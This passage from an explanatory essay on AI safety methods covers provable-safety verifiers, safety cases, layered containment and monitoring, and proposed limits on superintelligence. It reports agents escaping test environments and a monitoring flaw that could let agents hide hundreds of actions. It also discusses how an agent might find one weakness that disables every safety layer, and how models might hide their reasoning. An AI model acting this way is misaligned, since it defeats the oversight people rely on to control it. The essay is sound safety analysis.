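Another approach is to ask for a proof about an AI's effects instead of its reasoning. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other researchers proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI will have only acceptable effects or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

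The impossibility results don't rule out using a verifier to check an AI's plans, because the verifier can reject any plan it can't check. It also doesn't matter if nobody understands how the AI came up with a plan.

Critics, including Andrew Dickson in an essay the same year, object that such a proof is only about the model. Suppose the warehouse AI has a proof that no room will fall below 5°C, and the model assumes the loading doors are shut at night. If a driver leaves one open in January, the pipes may freeze even though the proof is correct. The owner could add a sensor that switches control to a simple backup heater when the temperature stops matching the model. But this only works if there is a safe backup, and many decisions don't have one, such as giving patients a drug, which can't be taken back once they have swallowed it.

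The objection is more serious for an AI that is strongly uncontainable, because such an AI knows facts that the people who wrote the model don't. In the 11th century, a careful model of a house might have implied that nothing could make it colder than the coldest air, water or ice nearby. An air conditioner would have broken that guarantee. The proposal is therefore most promising in domains people understand well, such as heating and electricity grids. It is much less promising for an AI that deals with people, because nobody has a reliable mathematical model of how people will react.

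### Safety cases

Developers who can't prove that an AI system is safe can still make a case that it is. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular context. Engineers have long used safety cases in dangerous industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable AI systems should also be able to explain why their systems don't pose an unacceptable risk.

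A safety case for the warehouse AI might include the claim that the AI can't overheat the building, because a mechanical cut-off turns off the boiler at 20°C and an engineer tests the cut-off every month. It might also include the claim that the AI can't disable the sprinklers, because it has no connection to them. The owner can check both claims without being able to predict or explain any of the AI's decisions.

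Such claims are harder to make about an AI that writes its own programs and uses the internet, so the argument must depend more on what the AI is trying to do. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025) quotes a commitment of this kind from Anthropic's policy at the time, under which the company would identify the main risks from models "pursuing misaligned goals" and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

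OpenAI took up the idea after several of its agents got out of their test environments. On 28 September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. Most proposals apply to the release of a system, but an earlier requirement makes sense if a model can cause harm during training. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

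The guidelines cover technical measures, such as containment and monitoring, and rules for the company itself, under which staff would record their objections before a run and senior leaders would have to approve it. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the list but doubted that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He wanted OpenAI to count any harmful intention or attempt by a model as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. He also worried about relying on a list of known risks. Cognitive uncontainability makes this a reasonable worry, because a list can't include a strategy that nobody has thought of.

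OpenAI had made safety cases part of its process by 18 November 2026, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to the post, OpenAI can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depends heavily on isolating its models and monitoring them. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also uses several layers of protection, in case one fails.

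If three safety layers each miss one dangerous action in a hundred, and their failures are independent, only one in a million gets past all three. But if one dangerous action in a thousand exploits a weakness that disables all the layers at once, the combined failure rate is about a thousand times higher. An intelligent agent might look for this kind of weakness. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations said they had not verified this.

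### Limiting how far AI gets ahead

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a more recent proposal from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, for shared standards that limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. Under the proposal, the limits could rise as safety methods improved, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one.

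This is close to Yampolskiy's position on very capable systems, but it treats his conclusion as a reason to slow down rather than stop. It also fits the evidence better than a permanent ban on anything people can't fully predict, since people already manage many such systems.

The hard part is deciding where to set the limits. OpenAI suggests basing them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of ten means the model's prediction is about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

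Perplexity also doesn't directly measure what people can follow. A model could become better at predicting text without becoming harder to supervise, or learn to hide its reasoning without any change in its perplexity. OpenAI proposes that the criteria for crossing the first limit focus on whether people can still monitor the models, which is closer to what matters. But it also says that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, and nobody has measured how far human understanding can keep up.
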